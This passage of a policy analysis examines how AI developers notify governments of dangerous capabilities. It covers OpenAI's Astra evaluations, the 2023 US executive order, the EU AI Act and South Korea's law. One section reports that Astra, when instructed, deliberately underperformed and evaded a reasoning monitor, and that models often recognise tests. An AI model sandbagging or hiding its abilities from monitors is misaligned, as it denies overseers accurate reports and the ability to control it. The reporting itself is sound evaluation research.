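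OpenAI's security experts also watched Astra attack real software. They gave it a goal, source code and common tools, but no hints. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

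Irregular, an outside security laboratory, tested Astra on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Based on all this evidence, OpenAI rated the model Critical. The rating is reasonable, but the threshold requires "many" hardened systems and OpenAI describes two in detail. A company that wanted to avoid the label could have used the same evidence to argue that Astra had not met the threshold.

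### Automation of AI research

To test Astra's ability to do AI research, OpenAI gave it 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, below the level OpenAI had set as an indication of High capability. In another test, Astra sped up the training of a small language model on a single chip, but OpenAI notes that this does not show it could design and run training at the frontier. OpenAI concluded that Astra was below High. Eleven weeks later, it rated the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, as High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

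Anthropic also tracks the pace of its own development, and reported in September that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling. Pace is closer to what people worry about than a bug-fixing score, but its baseline is harder to find because nobody can observe the same company working without AI. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's similar finding for a later model. He cites an estimate by METR that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. METR's figure concerned a newer internal model, so it doesn't directly contradict Anthropic. Still, an estimate of 1.9 that could be off by half can't establish whether the company is above or below a threshold of 2.

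### How tests understate and overstate danger

Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its shorter cyber tasks to allow comparisons over time, and acknowledges that this understates their capabilities. OpenAI describes its own results as a lower bound, since better prompting, further training or longer runs could reveal greater capabilities.

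Models can also recognise that they are being tested. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of this in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. A model that recognises a test may still try its best, so OpenAI examined whether Astra could hide its ability when told to. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did this covertly. The experiment makes a low score less reassuring, though it doesn't show that Astra underperforms without being told to. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI saw more signs of test recognition in the November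 version.

Contamination, undefended networks and written questions about practical skills can all make a model look more dangerous than it is. Saturation, where every new model passes a test, can mislead in either direction. The developer gets the same warning each time, even when a model is hardly more dangerous than the last, and the test can't show when a model far exceeds the passing mark. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest individual cyber tasks on every attempt, so those tasks can't show how much harder a task it could solve.

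### "Cannot rule out"

If a model fails an easy test despite serious attempts at elicitation, it probably lacks the dangerous capability, but if it passes, it may or may not have it. When a model passes, developers often make a precautionary finding, applying the safeguards for a dangerous model without having shown that the model is dangerous. They may write that they "cannot rule out" a capability, or that they are "treating" the model as High.

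A simple calculation shows why this can make sense for notices too. Suppose an unnecessary notice costs c, a missed one costs m, and the developer puts the probability that the model has the capability at p. Giving notice has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c, and saying nothing has an expected cost of p × m. Notice is therefore the cheaper choice when

p > c / (c + m)

If a missed notice is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary one, the developer should notify the government once the probability that its model has the dangerous capability exceeds 5%, even though it would still think the model was probably safe. A law that applies only when a developer "knows" of a capability requires near certainty. "Reasonably believes" also seems to require much more than 5%, though a court might read it more broadly.

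Lawmakers could require notice whenever a developer "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, but developers can rule out less as tests saturate. OpenAI made a precautionary finding in biology in July 2025 and another in September 2026. If every such finding required a notice, officials would receive much the same warning with each new model. A developer that had tested very little would also meet the standard most easily, because it could rule out almost nothing.

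### When did OpenAI know about Astra?

OpenAI publicly moved from a precautionary finding to a firm one, which shows how much the wording of a knowledge standard matters. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra and had reached this conclusion the night before. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) stated that the company believed Astra did meet it. OpenAI began the rollout two days later, starting with a limited set of organisations (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

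| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's position | End of a seven-day clock |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August | Concludes internally that it cannot rule out Critical | 13 August |
| 7 August | Announces that conclusion | 14 August |
| 18 August | Reports preliminary evidence that Astra may be Critical | 25 August |
| 1 September | Announces that it believes Astra is Critical | 8 September |
| 3 September | Begins the rollout | |

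OpenAI faced no such deadline, because the seven-day limit comes from Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, which is only a bill. If the Act had been in force and the August announcement had counted as knowledge, notice would have been due on 14 August, 20 days before the rollout. If only the September announcement had counted, notice would have been due on 8 September, five days after the rollout began. In that case, OpenAI could have released its first Critical model before notifying the government and still met the deadline.

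In practice, officials could read OpenAI's public August announcement, in which the company promised to work with government agencies on testing. A less open company would have published nothing then, and the gap between the two deadlines would matter much more.

The argument for the earlier date is that OpenAI had already seen a significant advance in its evaluations, consulted experts and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. A company that changes its operations because of a danger has some difficulty claiming that it had no reasonable belief in that danger. The argument against is that "cannot rule out" literally means the company had not decided, and OpenAI spent the following weeks gathering more evidence. The September announcement does not say when OpenAI reached its firmer conclusion, so even under a strict standard of actual knowledge,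 the notification period might have begun before 1 September.

The legal trigger can also differ from the company's label. The cyber trigger in Moran's bill, which covers capabilities that could materially help serious attacks, may be easier to meet than OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI had been treating models as High in cybersecurity since February. A regulator could argue that one of those earlier models had already met the bill's test, and that OpenAI should have given notice months before anyone outside the company had heard of Astra.

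A more precise law could count the deadline for notice from the day a developer first concludes internally that a model may have a listed capability, and require an update before release. For Astra, that would have meant a short notice by 13 August and a fuller one by 3 September. The developer would still decide when to run the tests and when to record its conclusions, so it could delay notice by putting off either.

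## Training-run and red-team reports under the 2023 US executive order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to report based on the size of the model they were training or planning to train. The duty therefore did not depend on whether a developer "knew" that a model was dangerous. Companies also had to submit their test results, whatever the outcome. Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023) sets out the duty and gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports.

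### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 covered companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one with many uses and at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning to predict missing pieces of the data). The model also had to perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it performed very well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model whose safeguards made it refuse to help with weapons still counted if it had the underlying ability.

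A covered company had to tell the government about any current or planned training and how it protected the training process against sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned the model weights, who possessed them, and what physical and digital security protected them. The owner and the possessor can be different companies, for example when a developer stores its weights on a cloud provider's machines, and a thief may need to get past only one company's security.

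Once a model existed, the company had to report how it performed in red-team tests and what the company had done to make it safer. The order gave NIST 270 days to write guidance on this testing. Until NIST did so, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on

- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- the discovery of software vulnerabilities and the development of exploits for them;
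- the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, which would probably include the work of today's AI agents;
- the possibility that the model could replicate itself or spread.

This interim list is narrower than the definition. It omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as deception. The order also covered only the results of testing "that the company has conducted" and did not require any company to conduct tests.

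Anyone, including an individual, who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had a separate duty to report its existence, location and computing power, even if they never trained a model themselves.

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty covered general models trained with more than 10^26 operations and biological models trained with more than 10^23. It also covered any computing cluster whose machines were in a single data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

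The order's two general thresholds covered both models trained with more than 10^26 operations and clusters that could train one in about a month. A cluster with a maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second, the threshold for reporting, would complete 10^26 operations in 11.6 days at full speed, or 29 days at a more realistic 40%. It would need about 320,000 Nvidia A100 chips. A company using a cluster half that size would not have to report the cluster, but it would still have to report the training run.

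The order also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The provider would have to identify the customer and disclose the training run. This part relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and the duty fell on a company that might know very little about what the model could do.

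### From one survey to a quarterly rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls and surveys defence industries, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning models covered by the order (Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). That day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said companies would have to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model", as quoted in the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. Her description was much broader than the order, which covered only the largest models. Companies had 30 days to answer, and Raimondo told Reuters that any company unwilling to comply was "a red flag for me" (Shepardson, 2024).

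Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said in Carrier Management (2024) that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". Section 4.2 could not guarantee this because it required reports "on an ongoing basis" but did not tie them to a release date, set a safety standard for models, or give Commerce the power to hold a model back.

In September 2024, BIS proposed to replace the one-off survey with permanent quarterly reporting. One of its officials said the aim was to "identify capabilities emerging at the frontier of AI research" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). Under the draft, companies would email BIS by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. They would report any training run of more than 10^26 operations and any large computing cluster they acquired or developed, including any planned for the following six months.

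BIS would then send questions on all the subjects in section 4.2, and could add others. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete filing and seven days to answer any request for clarification. A company that stopped all reportable activities would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing with BIS.

Any run planned more than three months ahead would appear in at least one notice before it began. But a company that decided on 16 April to start training in May would not have to tell BIS until 15 July.

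Red-team results could take longer to reach the government. Suppose a developer reports a planned run in April, finishes training in August, and discovers on 5 September that the model can break into well-defended networks. Its next notice is due on 15 October. If BIS takes a week to send its questions and the company uses its full 30 days to answer, the government receives the finding on 21 November, 11 weeks after the discovery. BIS might get it sooner by asking the company to clarify earlier answers, but it would have to guess that there was something to ask about. The draft rule did not require developers to report discoveries between the quarterly dates, so the developer could release the model in October without breaking the rule. Under the seven-day limit in Representative Moran's later bill, notice would be due on 12 September.

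BIS also changed the technical conditions:

| Condition | Executive order (October 2023) | Proposed rule (September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| General models | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | A training run using more than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Location of a cluster | A single data centre | No such condition |
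| Network speed | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Maximum speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, without sparsity |

Removing the single-building condition would stop a company from avoiding the duty by spreading a cluster across neighbouring data centres. The higher network speed requirement would narrow the duty, because clusters with slower links would no longer count. Sparsity, a shortcut in which chips skip some multiplications by zero, can double a chip's advertised speed, so excluding it gives a more realistic figure.

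The switch from models to training runs could have opened a loophole. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example passes 10^26 operations only if its pre-training and reinforcement learning count together, as they appear to under the order's wording. The draft defined training to include fine-tuning but did not say whether companies should add the stages together, so a developer could have argued that it had carried out two runs, each below the threshold.

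BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the paperwork would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each for 15 companies. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, submitted by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds. Chaudhry (2024) wanted the rule to go further. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, he asked for fuller quarterly reports on red-teaming and safety practices, a chip registry and a confidential channel for workers at AI companies. Such a channel could have helped in the September example, because an employee who saw the test results could have reported them without waiting for the next quarterly date.

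### Did the Defense Production Act allow this?

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could direct private industry towards military needs. Section 705 lets the president demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. This power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a 2024 Institute for Law & AI paper by Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, reports that the Commerce Department has mostly used the power to survey particular industries and last surveyed AI in 1994.

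BIS argued that makers of military equipment, radar and security software increasingly use AI, so the government needs to know which American companies can supply powerful models and whether those models are reliable and secure. It also argued that officials must know about dangerous capabilities to prepare the defence industry for enemies who might use them. The case for requiring red-team reports depended heavily on this last argument, which is the furthest from the Act's original purpose.

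Attorneys general from 20 states signed a comment raising legal objections in February 2024, and one critic complained that the Defense Production Act "is about production", not restriction. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* called such uses novel expansions and asked Congress to consider reforms before renewing the Act.

Mehra (2025) gives a fuller version of the critics' case in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center. Mehra argues that the president has discretion only in administering the Act, which exists to secure goods and services for national defence. Earlier presidents used it for tangible needs such as minerals, pipelines and ventilators, whereas AI is not in short supply. Mehra expects a court to look for a close "nexus" between an order and the purposes of its statute, as a federal appeals court did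 in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a case about government procurement. A court might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to read powers of great economic or political significance into general statutory language.

Much of Mehra's evidence comes from the wrong part of the order. The aims she considers too vague, such as preventing fraud and labelling AI-generated content, appear in its opening statements of purpose. Section 4.2 covers biological weapons, software exploits and the theft of model weights. Mehra also thinks courts would probably defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities in order to counter foreign adversaries, which is close to part of what section 4.2 did. She gives no figures to support her suggestion that the costs might be large enough to trigger the major questions doctrine. At $200 an hour, the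 5,000 hours a year that BIS estimated would cost the whole industry $1 million, not counting any cost of delaying products. Her suspicion that the government wanted the information to design future regulation is harder to answer, because an industrial survey is supposed to serve the Act's own purposes.

Bullock and his co-authors reply that section 705 does not require an emergency. At most, the information must be relevant to national defence, which the Act defines broadly, and the government already lists AI among the technologies that matter to national security. They answer the production objection by treating safety testing as part of manufacturing. In 2018, BIS used section 705 to study the supply chain of the C-17 military transport aircraft, and more than ten pages of its assessment covered physical and cyber security.

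Bullock and colleagues also concede that the order's use of section 705 was unusual. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H.W. Bush warned that collecting such data from companies in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers, though his remark had no legal force. More importantly, earlier surveys described an industry at one moment, while the order required companies to keep reporting indefinitely.

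The January 2024 survey had a fairly strong legal basis, since BIS had run similar surveys for decades. The quarterly rule would have been easier to challenge in court because it turned an occasional study into something much closer to permanent supervision. Nobody had sued by July 2024, and Mehra was still discussing how a court might rule in January 2025, so the legal question remains open.

In February 2026, the next administration's Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act, the basis for Biden's reporting duty, to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, points out that Republicans had called the reporting duty "overreach", though it was far less coercive than Hegseth's threat. He adds that Biden's precedent makes it harder for a company to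 argue that the Act does not apply to AI at all.

### What the government received

In October 2024, the Commerce Department announced in *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) that developers had notified it of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. The department did not say how many companies had reported, which models they had described or whether any result had worried officials.

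The White House announced in January 2024 that companies "now must share this information", as Fox News reported, but by July Commerce had published almost nothing about the questions in its survey. The September notice gave the survey's date and an estimate of zero to 15 companies, a strangely wide range for a bureau that had been collecting answers since the winter.

Some of this secrecy was deliberate. Under Section 705, officials may publish what companies submit only if the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence. Companies are more likely to describe their security weaknesses candidly under such a rule. But BIS has published assessments based on earlier industrial surveys, so it could probably have released the number of reports, or the number of models with worrying results, without identifying any company.

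It is also unclear which models the red-team results concerned. BIS wrote in September 2024 that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The two models that Epoch AI later estimated at more than 10^26 operations, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, came out after the order had ended. Companies may have reported on unreleased models, or on smaller ones that they did not have to include. xAI released Grok-3 four weeks after the revocation and must have planned and largely trained it while the order was in force. There is no public record of whether xAI told Commerce about it.

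The duty showed that a government can use an existing law to start collecting such reports within three months, and that developers will respond. The public record does not show that any report led officials to warn someone, repair a system or change a policy. By October 2024, Commerce had also tested a new model before its release under a voluntary agreement, so even a well-informed official might have struggled to tell which arrangement the government had learned more from.

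President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among dozens of Biden-era orders and memoranda and gives no separate reason for ending the AI reports. The 2025 order also required senior advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. The revoked AI order had lasted almost 15 months, but less than 12 had passed since the survey went out, so quarterly reporting would barely have completed its first year.

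The proposed rule never took effect. The entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), still described it as a proposal in November 2024, and Commerce does not appear to have finalised or formally withdrawn it since. The draft cited the revoked order as part of its authority and took most of its content from that order, so BIS would have to rewrite the rule before adopting it.

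The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports but left in place BIS's authority to conduct industrial surveys. BIS received that authority through Executive Order 13603 of 2012, which is not on Trump's list of revoked orders. A later administration could therefore send AI companies much the same survey without a new statute, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Defense Production Act. As of February 2026, Congress had extended the act only through September of that year, according to Rozenshtein.

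## Notification in the European Union and South Korea

The EU's AI Act, like the 2023 US order, uses training compute to decide who must report. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and because it is set by statute, a new government cannot revoke it in a day. It applies to providers, roughly the companies that develop a model and put it on the EU market under their own name. The notice contains little more than a figure for training compute. Developers provide information about what the model can do later, mostly in documents they send under a voluntary code.

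### Which models need a notice

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is classed as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This definition depends on how a model compares with others, not on how dangerous it is. A model that could help someone make a known pathogen might meet the definition one year and fall short of it three years later, when better models exist, though it would be just as useful to a terrorist. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities.

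The European Commission's *Article 52* bases the duty to notify on a model's capabilities, so on its face a small model that matched the best ones would also need a notice. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a narrower interpretation. Until the Commission adopts further benchmarks, a model needs a notice only if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, or if it is a high-impact model that another company has modified heavily enough. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold for a heavy modification at one-third of the original model's training compute, which would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations for a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25. Under this interpretation, a model such as o3-mini would need no notice if it stayed below 10^25. The guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, but the Commission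 bases its enforcement on them, so it is unlikely to act against a provider that follows them.

The Act also applies only to models that a provider places on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. A company that trained a dangerous model purely for its own research, with no plan to offer it in Europe, would probably not have to give notice. The FAQ does treat internal use as placing on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that answers customers' emails would count, but one that only helps engineers design its successor might not. Many of the worries about automated AI research concern this second kind of use.

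### When a provider "knows"

A provider must give notice "without delay" and within two weeks after the model meets the requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met". Under the guidelines, a provider may therefore have to give notice before training is complete, if it can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to meet the requirement. The guidelines rely on a recital to the Act, which says that training takes considerable planning and that companies allocate the computing power in advance. Providers should therefore estimate the total computing power before they start the large pre-training run.

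A run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations spread evenly over 90 days uses 4 × 10^23 operations a day and reaches 10^25 on day 25. Suppose the developer settles its estimate 30 days before the run begins.

| Event | Day of the run |
|---|---|
| Developer estimates 3.6 × 10^25 operations | 30 days before the start |
| Notice due, counting from the estimate | 16 days before the start |
| Model reaches 10^25 operations | Day 25 |
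| Notice due if the clock started only at the crossing | Day 39 |
| Run ends | Day 90 |

The planning rule brings the deadline forward by almost eight weeks. It is also much easier to enforce than a rule based on what a company "knows" about a model's abilities, because chip reservations and budgets are dated.

A company that decides on training in stages may be able to notify later. It could plan a run of 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, and decide two months later to add 4 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning. The guidelines require providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their actual and expected compute use, so the two-week notification period would begin no later than the second decision. If the company had added such training to all its previous models, the Commission could argue that it should have foreseen the total from the start.

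The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. A model estimated at 9 × 10^24 could therefore use as much as 1.17 × 10^25, and any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24 leaves some chance that the model will exceed the threshold. The guidelines call for monitoring in these cases, but not notification.

They also settle several of Ball and Ramakrishnan's questions about how to count computation. Providers generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a model writes 100 samples of private training data and the developer keeps the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. Providers may leave out evaluations, red-teaming and exploratory research that only informs the researchers. They may also leave out the computation used to train the teacher model in distillation. The 30-billion-parameter student in the earlier example therefore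 stays at about 1.7 × 10^24 operations and does not need a notice, however much it learned from a teacher that did need one.

The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Companies therefore don't have to file a notice for every version, but one notice covers versions with very different abilities. Under the Commission's interpretation, the improvement that AISI found in the later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview would not require a second notice.

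### What the notice contains, and how a provider can contest it

For a model over the threshold, the notice should give the estimated compute to two significant figures, for example 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the provider estimated it. The guidelines do not ask for test results or a description of the model's safeguards at this stage, understandably, since there may be no model to test. But an official could not tell from two such notices which model would later have a dangerous capability, such as hacking into a bank.

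A provider may argue in its notice that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It must then describe the capabilities the model has shown or is expected to show, with actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission strongly advises adding any other information relevant to capability, such as the model's design, its training data and the tools it will use. As a result, the Commission initially learns most about the models whose developers claim they pose no systemic risk.

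Planned or existing safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, don't exempt a model from the class, because the risk remains and the provider must keep managing it. Biden's order took the same approach.

The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds 10^25. A model at 1.2 × 10^25 would have a reasonable case once the leading models use ten times as much compute, since it would no longer be among the most advanced. Such claims could become common as more companies pass the threshold.

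Making the argument does not suspend any duty, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. If the Commission intends to reject the argument, it sends the provider a draft and hears its reply. A rejection confirms that the model has belonged to the systemic-risk class since it met the condition. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end on the day it tells the provider, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. For example, a provider that won an exception by forecasting poor coding results would have to notify the Commission if the finished model turned out to be excellent at coding.

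### Designation and the public list

The Commission can also act without a notice. If it discovers a model that a provider should have reported, it may designate the model and fine the provider. It may also designate a model below the threshold, based on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output, including biological sequences. They also include benchmarks and evaluations of capability, which cover the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The remaining criteria are the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access, and the number of registered end-users.

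The Commission could apply these criteria to a small model that is very good at hacking. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel, which can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, the panel has 60 independent experts, and the authorities have introduced a confidential tool for whistleblowers. Outside experts will mostly see models that companies have already released, so an insider is more likely to warn the authorities in time.

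A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The wait is long for a model that competitors may soon overtake, but it stops providers from reopening the case every few weeks.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It gives no date for the first list. A full list would let outsiders notice a missing model, which they can't do when notices stay confidential.

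### What the AI Office receives after the notice

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. In the Commission's view, the duty to report incidents covers the theft of weights even if nobody is hurt, whereas California's covers such theft only if it results in death or injury. The Article does not itself specify when a provider must send its test results to the Commission.

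The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills much of this gap. Independent experts wrote the Code, which the EU published on 10 July 2025, and companies may sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to systemic-risk models. Signatories send the documents they produce under this chapter to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

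The safety and security framework describes how the company assesses and manages risk across its models. It defines risk tiers, explains when the company considers a risk acceptable, and sets out the safeguards for each tier. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. This estimate is closer to a warning about future capabilities than anything in the Article 52 notice.

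The model report describes a single model's design, capabilities and intended uses, the risks identified, and the evaluations and safeguards. It includes any reports from outside evaluators. The company must also explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that judgement would no longer hold.

| Document | Main content | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Article 52 notice | Estimated compute and method | Two weeks after the provider knows the model will cross the line |
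| Safety and security framework | Risk tiers, safeguards and forecasts | Complete within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before release; to the AI Office within five business days of completion |
| Model report | Capabilities, tests, safeguards and the case for release | By the time of release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Updated model report | Changes to the model or its risks | Within five business days of completion; generally at least every six months for a company's most capable models |

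The AI Office may allow the 15 extra days only if it believes the company is acting in good faith, and the company must still give its reasons for going ahead in the interim report.

If OpenAI released Astra in the EU on 3 September 2026, the first day of the rollout, its model report was due that day, or by 24 September with the extension. The Code sets no separate deadline for reporting a dangerous capability found during development. Without OpenAI's public announcement, the Commission might therefore have learned that Astra could be Critical only four weeks after the company first concluded this internally, and might have waited seven weeks for the full account.

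The European Commission hopes to close part of the gap informally. It encourages close cooperation during training and expects "proactive reporting" from providers of systemic-risk models. A company that wants a smooth launch has good reason to cooperate, but if it has an awkward test result, it also has a reason to wait until the report is due.

### The record up to December 2026

The first notices were due on 16 August 2025, two weeks after the duty took effect, from companies already training or planning a systemic-risk model for later release. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. This extension should cover Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. Because the Commission treats later development as part of the same model, the extension may also cover new versions built on an old pre-training run.

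The European Commission reports in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that the AI Office received information and held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers during the first year. It does not give the number of notices or name any notified model, so, as with the American survey of 2024, the public can see that a channel exists but not how well it works.

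Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, according to the same page. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported in 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. A company that refuses must still give the Article 52 notice, because the statute itself requires it. It also has to show by other means that it meets Article 55, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

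Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, and require providers to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that evaluations can take place before release. These powers go well beyond those in Moran's bill, but it is unclear whether the AI Office has enough staff to use them.

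Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent infringement. The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can also fine providers for ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers or refusing access for an evaluation. Before imposing a fine, it must share its preliminary findings with the provider and hear its response. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

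The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to companies that the Commission has not named and asked about safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in the informal dialogues. Arab48 reported in October that more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, had replied, but it described the replies as concerning safety and security. According to Mondaq, both sets concern duties that come after the notice, so they provide little evidence about whether any company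 failed to notify. A request is also an early step and does not establish that a company has broken the law.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, left the threshold at 10^25, and the official text still showed that figure in late November.

### South Korea's later and narrower duty

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 covers AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a level set by decree, which the government put at 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Under the decree, the system must also use the most advanced technology and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or fundamental rights. The developer of the model in the example above, at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, would have to notify the European Commission before training but would not have to notify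 the South Korean government.

An operator over the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Korean filing is therefore closer to the European model report than to the Article 52 notice. Officials should learn more about the dangers from it than from a compute figure, but the Act does not require a separate warning when a company plans a training run or discovers a dangerous capability.

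When the Act took effect, Korean officials said that no existing model in the country or abroad met all the conditions, so the duty initially applied to no one. Epoch AI had already estimated that two models exceeded 10^26 operations, so either the ministry did not accept such estimates or the extra conditions excluded those models. The penalties are light. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and it applies to defying a corrective order, not directly to a missing submission. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

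China requires providers to make a filing before releasing public generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, so this duty does not depend on dangerous capability in the sense used here.

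## State laws that require summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments

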